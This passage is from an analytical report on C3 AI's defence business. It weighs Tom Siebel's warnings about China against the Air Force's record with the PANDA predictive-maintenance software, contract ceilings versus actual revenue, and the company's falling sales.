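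The software can't fix much of the problem, because a warning is useful only if the mechanic has a replacement part. When GAO visited, Air Force officials said they had no extra parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 and too few for the B-1. The office responsible for PANDA had no authority to order more. Early replacement can temporarily worsen a shortage, because a unit needs the new part before it can send the old one for overhaul. PANDA produces supply forecasts for up to five years ahead, which should help planners order sooner, but it can't help when a manufacturer has stopped making the part, a common problem with the C-5. In September 2026 the Air Force began a campaign to get more B-1s and B-52s ready by speeding up parts deliveries and depot repairs, according to *Air Force launches B-52, B-1 readiness campaign* (Stassis, 2026).

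Aircraft age also affects readiness. Air Force fighters were 27.7 years old on average in 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military's Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040*. Yet CBO expects the availability of American fighters to decline through 2040 even though the fleet will be younger, and the F-35's record shows that new aircraft can also spend much of their time out of service. Air Force officials blamed late software, scarce parts and corrosion for part of the F-35's drop in availability in 2025. The Government Accountability Office also attributes readiness problems to two decades of constant deployments and competition with private companies for skilled depot workers.

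These problems began long before PANDA. Only 4 of 49 military aircraft types met their readiness goals in most years from fiscal 2011 to 2021, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2022). Blaming C3 AI for the decline would be unfair, but the long record of failure also makes Siebel's promise of a large, quick improvement less plausible.

The Air Force could settle much of the argument by publishing results for aircraft types before and after they joined PANDA, but neither it nor C3 AI appears to have done so. GAO found in 2022 that the Air Force had no specific measure of whether predictive maintenance worked. The Air Force agreed to develop measures and monitor results, but as of January 2026 GAO still listed both recommendations as open. The DOD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) called for a standard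 way to tell which parts mechanics had removed because of a forecast, without which it is hard to attribute any improvement to the software.

### Adopting quickly and adopting well

Several analysts agree with Siebel that adoption is the main problem. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, argued that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race. Both are former officials at the Pentagon, where Radha Plumb ran the AI office. They complained that the Pentagon runs impressive pilot projects that never spread, and gave the example of predictive maintenance, which already works on some aircraft. Scharre, who has also warned about rushed weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI was only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He described the rivalry with China as an "adoption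 competition" rather than an arms race. He said that working out how to use a technology matters most, and that this may not require having it first or having the best version.

C3's history supports the complaint. The E-3 application took six months, but the Air Force did not make PANDA its official system until about six years after the 2017 contract. Even then, most of the work of getting mechanics to act on the forecasts remained. This suggests that Siebel's remedy is incomplete. Small experiments solve the problem of getting started, but the Pentagon has had more trouble afterwards with spare parts, training, permission to connect to military networks, and finding someone with the authority to change routines.

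The argument against faster adoption is strongest where mistakes would do the most harm. Scharre told Rodriguez that competition could push armed forces to let machines make decisions faster than people can follow, and that people tend to trust automation too much. Some systems are also very hard to test. A system that predicts surprise attacks can't be tested in real conditions the way a driverless car can, because nobody has a good set of real surprise attacks to test it on.

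Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, recommended that the Air Force start with tedious, fairly simple tasks and try new tools where little can go wrong. Crews should not, for instance, first try a new fuel-planning program on a flight across an ocean. Predictive maintenance fits this advice well because a false alarm usually wastes only a part and some labour, provided that mechanics keep doing the routine checks that safety depends on.

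Testing can make adoption faster, because a faulty first version can leave users less willing to trust a better one. GAO described a Navy trial in which a ship's crew ignored maintenance warnings, partly because the algorithms behind them were wrong. The Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the warnings.

Siebel's call for speed is therefore convincing for maintenance but much less so for weapons. He sees maintenance as a step toward wider military uses, including cyberwarfare and robots that cross minefields, and suggested to C4ISRNET that AI could lock on to a target 1,000 times faster than a human. Success with engine parts would be poor evidence that such systems are ready. Keeping a human in the loop, as Siebel proposes, offers some protection, but a person who has a second to approve a target may not exercise much judgement.

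In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a Pentagon AI strategy stating that moving too slowly had become a greater risk than moving imperfectly. The strategy merged overlapping innovation offices into a smaller group under the chief technology officer, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. It also set a goal of making new commercial models available to the military within 30 days of their public release. The Department of the Air Force followed in April with plans to become an "AI-first force", according to an announcement by Edwards Air Force Base.

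This is close to what Siebel had asked for, although The Cipher Brief judged that the budget did not match it. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was still turning prototypes into systems that people trust in operations. A deadline for installing new models doesn't solve that problem, and may make it worse if testing can't keep up.

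A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that same year also complicated Siebel's complaint about reluctant technology companies. Anthropic was the first AI company to put frontier models on classified government networks and had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk for refusing to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic was willing to serve the military but refused some of the work, as Siebel himself has done.

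## The China argument in C3 AI's sales to the government

Around 2024, Runtime asked Siebel why more than half of C3 AI's customers seemed to be government bodies or companies close to the defence industry. He replied that defence and intelligence agencies were very interested in AI and that "their concern is China". He had already said that leaders of all kinds were scared of falling behind, whether they were generals competing with China or car executives competing with other carmakers. Siebel thought both groups were right to worry. C3 AI can sell them much the same software.

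### From China to C3 AI

Nobody at C3 AI appears to have set out the whole sales case in one place, so the order below is an inference. Siebel or the company has stated most of the steps.

1. China is a threat in AI. Siebel has said this many times since 2018.
2. The Pentagon therefore has to adopt AI faster. In 2022 Siebel called this "vital to national security interests", in an announcement by C3 AI.
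3. Buying finished commercial software is faster than building custom systems. Stephen Ehikian, then chief executive, argued this in December 2025 on a panel about China, according to the transcript of the Reagan National Defense Forum's *Deterrence by Design* (2025).
4. C3 AI has such software and has shown that it works. The 2022 announcement promised "proven expertise", and in an account of an earlier event C3 AI said it solved complex problems in months rather than years.
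5. C3 AI is a safe choice because it turned China away. Siebel has often told the story of the refusal, but treating it as a reason to buy from C3 AI is an inference.

The third step matters most for sales. In its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2026), C3 AI said its main competition was organisations building their own AI systems, often with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton. It said these projects are slow and expensive and frequently fail, and that most of its customers had tried at least one before coming to C3 AI. Its customers' experience is weak evidence of a high failure rate, because an organisation whose own system worked would have had little reason to go to C3 AI. Booz Allen is also a C3 AI partner, and the two companies sell together to the Pentagon's AI office.

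Some buyers agree with the third step. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Reagan panel that he welcomed commercial technology, although some research is inherently military. But C3 AI's software is less finished than the argument implies. Ehikian told the same panel that the company spends most of its time connecting and cleaning the customer's data, which is custom work. The Air Force also waited a long time for PANDA to become its official system, even though it had bought a commercial product.

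The first three steps would also support buying from Palantir or any other company with a product ready. Even the fifth applies to Palantir, which told investors in 2020 that it would not work with the Chinese Communist Party. The China argument is mainly a reason to buy military AI soon, and a customer still needs another reason to choose C3 AI.

### Where C3 AI made the case

C3 AI treats Siebel's public appearances as marketing. In the marketing section of its annual report, the company mentions his keynote speeches and his interviews with outlets including CNBC and Yahoo Finance, both of which carried his warnings about war with China. It also mentions his book *Digital Transformation*, for which Condoleezza Rice wrote the foreword while she was a director of the company. C3 AI evidently thinks the interviews help it sell, though that doesn't mean Siebel is insincere in them.

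Siebel also spoke directly to military and intelligence officials, whom C3 hosted at a hotel in Pentagon City on 4 December, probably in 2018. The company's account gives no year, but it mentions the Defense Security Service, which was renamed in 2019. Siebel opened the event with a speech on AI in defence. An Air Force officer and a C3 vice-president then explained how the Air Force was using C3's readiness software. Officials from the Defense Security Service and the Defense Information Systems Agency described overhauling their security processes with C3's platform.

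Carahsoft's *AI Transformation of Defense and Intelligence*, which seems to be the agenda for the same event, lists a retired vice admiral as moderator. Neither the agenda nor C3's account mentions China. Serving officials who vouched for the software may have helped sales more than any warning about China did.

C3 AI returned to Pentagon City on 8 September 2022 for its first AI Defense Forum. The speakers included retired generals Jack Keane and John Hyten, who until the previous November had been vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the American military. The announcement of the forum was about adopting AI faster and again did not name China.

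Hyten later became a director of C3 AI. When the company appointed Ehikian in 2025, Hyten said that "the global race for AI leadership" was accelerating and that Ehikian would make C3 AI the standard for AI in national security, according to GovConWire. He didn't name China either, but most people in the defence business would have taken him to mean it.

The Reagan panel's title mentioned China. Ehikian shared the stage with Paparo and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, so C3 AI was making its case to people who could influence what the Pentagon bought. Ehikian said that "speed is a competitive advantage" and that producing software was not the government's job. He praised the administration for buying more commercial products. C3 AI stood to benefit from the administration's purchasing reforms, which Ehikian had helped design in his previous job.

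Ehikian's main example was Huntington Ingalls' shipyard at Newport News, where, he said, thousands of people scheduled production using hundreds of spreadsheets. If a part arrives out of sequence, it may sit on the dock and rust, and if a worker is absent, someone has to redo the schedule. C3 AI was working with the shipbuilder on a digital copy of the yard to work out which parts to make first and whom to assign. This is a sensible use of the software, and submarines matter in any conflict with China. Ehikian also said he thought the Columbia-class submarine was a decade behind schedule, but in 2024 the Navy had estimated that the first boat would be 12 to 16 months late. He called the C3 AI project a work in progress and gave no results.

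### Contract ceilings and actual spending

In January 2020 Siebel went on Bloomberg Technology to discuss what C3 AI (2020) described as its latest $95 million contract with the Pentagon, for software to keep military aircraft ready. He also talked about the country's vulnerability to cyberattacks. In December 2021 the company announced a five-year agreement worth up to $500 million that let any part of the Pentagon order its software. In May 2025 the Air Force office responsible for PANDA raised the ceiling on its C3 AI contract from $100 million to $450 million.

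All of these figures are the maximum that the government can order. Suppose the Air Force uses the $450 million contract to order a one-year subscription for $20 million. C3 AI adds $20 million to its bookings, then counts about $1.7 million as revenue each month as it provides the software. If the Air Force cancels after six months, C3 AI has earned about $10 million. The Air Force was allowed to order another $430 million but never had to. C3 AI told investors that government customers often sign for one year and may have the right to end a contract when it suits them.

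The Air Force added $350 million to the contract ceiling in the first month of C3 AI's fiscal 2026. C3 AI (2026) reported that its revenue from all customers fell to $250.3 million that year, from $389.1 million the year before. Even if all of that year's revenue had come from the Air Force, it would have equaled little more than half of the ceiling.

The $500 million agreement looks similar. To use it up in five years, agencies would have had to order $100 million of software a year, which is 40 percent of C3 AI's revenue in fiscal 2026. C3 AI's announcements of these deals give the maximum value, not the payments, so they don't show what the Pentagon has spent.

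On the company's earnings call of 3 June 2026, a UBS analyst asked how quickly work under the $450 million Air Force contract was growing. Siebel replied that he thought it was a $100 million contract. Someone told him that the Air Force had since increased it, and he said he did not know and would find out, according to the *Q4 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

Siebel had been back in charge for less than a month and said he had not followed the details of the business for the past four quarters. But the Air Force had raised the ceiling when he was already ill but still chief executive. He would have found it hard to miss an extra $350 million in actual orders, which was more than C3 AI's revenue for a year.

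### More federal orders, less revenue

Federal bookings rose 89 percent from a year earlier in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, according to C3 AI (2025), and federal, defence and aerospace customers accounted for about 45 percent of total bookings. In the third quarter, bookings from these customers rose 134 percent and their share reached 55 percent, according to Zacks' *C3.ai's Federal Momentum Builds*.

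Only some of this money came from the Pentagon, and some of it had little to do with China. C3 AI's listed customers in the third quarter included the Department of Agriculture, the Department of Energy, a NATO agency, the Royal Navy and the French defence company Thales. A customer group's share of bookings can also rise because other customers are buying less, and C3 AI's total revenue fell from $75.1 million in the second quarter to about $53 million in the third.

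C3 AI lost $470.4 million in fiscal 2026, its largest loss in at least three years. Siebel didn't mention China in his opening remarks on the June call. He called the company's recent sales performance "unspeakably horrible" but insisted the product was great and the customers were happy. He also said he had put the federal business under a new leader, which suggests he wasn't satisfied with the growth in federal bookings.

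In the following quarter, C3 AI signed 22 agreements, including some with the Marine Corps and the Defense Logistics Agency. Siebel said in a company release that "the plan is working", although revenue was only $52.4 million.

The results of 2 December 2026 were no better. Revenue fell 29 percent from a year earlier to $53.2 million, and C3 AI withdrew its full-year forecast of $210 million to $240 million, according to EconoTimes' *C3.ai Withdraws Fiscal 2027 Full-Year Guidance as SueWallSt Investigates Potential Claims* (2026). The company said revenue had become harder to predict because it was moving its business to C3 Code, now its only product. Prices start at $1,000 a month for unlimited users. The shares fell 34.5 percent the next day.

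C3 Code also complicates the sales case. For years C3 AI told customers not to build their own AI systems, and now it sells a tool for building them. The company says its packaged applications and security controls set C3 Code apart, and they may be a real advantage. But C3 AI acknowledged in its annual report that do-it-yourself projects increasingly use frontier AI coding tools, which rivals such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell. If those tools let an Air Force team build a decent maintenance application in a few weeks, custom software will no longer be the slow option, and a Pentagon in a hurry because of China will have less reason to buy from C3 AI.

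Palantir's record is another reason to doubt that the China argument does much to help C3 AI in particular. Palantir's leaders have warned about China at least as loudly as Siebel has, but the two companies' shares have performed very differently. In October 2026, 24/7 Wall St. calculated that $10,000 invested in Palantir three years earlier had grown to about $113,800, while the same amount in C3 AI had shrunk to about $4,500. Share prices reflect many things besides government sales.

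### Salesmanship and conviction

The simplest objection to Siebel is that he sells a remedy for the danger he warns about. As of June 2026, he and related entities held 49.6 percent of the votes in C3 AI. He had also just bought 6.17 million new shares from the company for about $69 million, which were worth about $44 million after the share price fell in December. He has a strong financial interest in the Pentagon spending more on AI, and he had made a similar pitch about China when he was selling grid software.

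In his defence, Siebel has given up business for his views. C3 AI refuses to do business in China, and Siebel says he turned down two American government requests that he found unethical. The refusal to sell in China is the better evidence that he believes what he says about the country, though C3 AI may have given up less than it seems, because an American defence supplier would have had trouble serving Chinese state customers anyway. The two refused requests show that he will sometimes give up government money, but they reveal little about whether he is sincere about China.

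C3 won its DIU contract in the autumn of 2017, and Siebel's first known public warning about China came in October 2018, so the warnings can't have won that contract. But he began warning about a war after he had a military customer, and within a few months of that first warning, C3 proposed to cover the whole Air Force fleet and probably held its first event in Pentagon City. These dates are consistent with a sales campaign, but Siebel could also have picked up the concern from his new customers, who were worried about China before they met him.

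There is little evidence that the rhetoric won later contracts either. Federal bookings grew quickly in fiscal 2026, when Siebel was saying almost nothing about China in public. The administration's preference for commercial software, Ehikian's contacts and the Air Force's existing use of PANDA are more obvious explanations. China may have come up more in private conversations with officials. Lobbying disclosures would be of limited help in checking this, because federal law requires lobbyists to report their subjects, the agencies they contacted and the money involved, but not their arguments.

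Siebel is probably sincere, since he has held the view for years and kept to the China policy when he could have dropped it. But his sincerity doesn't show that the software works. His claim that it can put 25 percent more aircraft in the air needs independent evidence, especially because he has an interest in the sale.

Some of C3 AI's critics have also had money at stake. In 2023, Kerrisdale Capital, which had sold C3 AI's shares short and so would profit if they fell, accused the company of serious accounting problems. C3 AI denied the charge and said Kerrisdale was trying to profit from a fall in the shares. Kerrisdale's complaints were largely about C3 AI's accounts, including its dealings with the energy company Baker Hughes, and have little bearing on whether Siebel is right about China.
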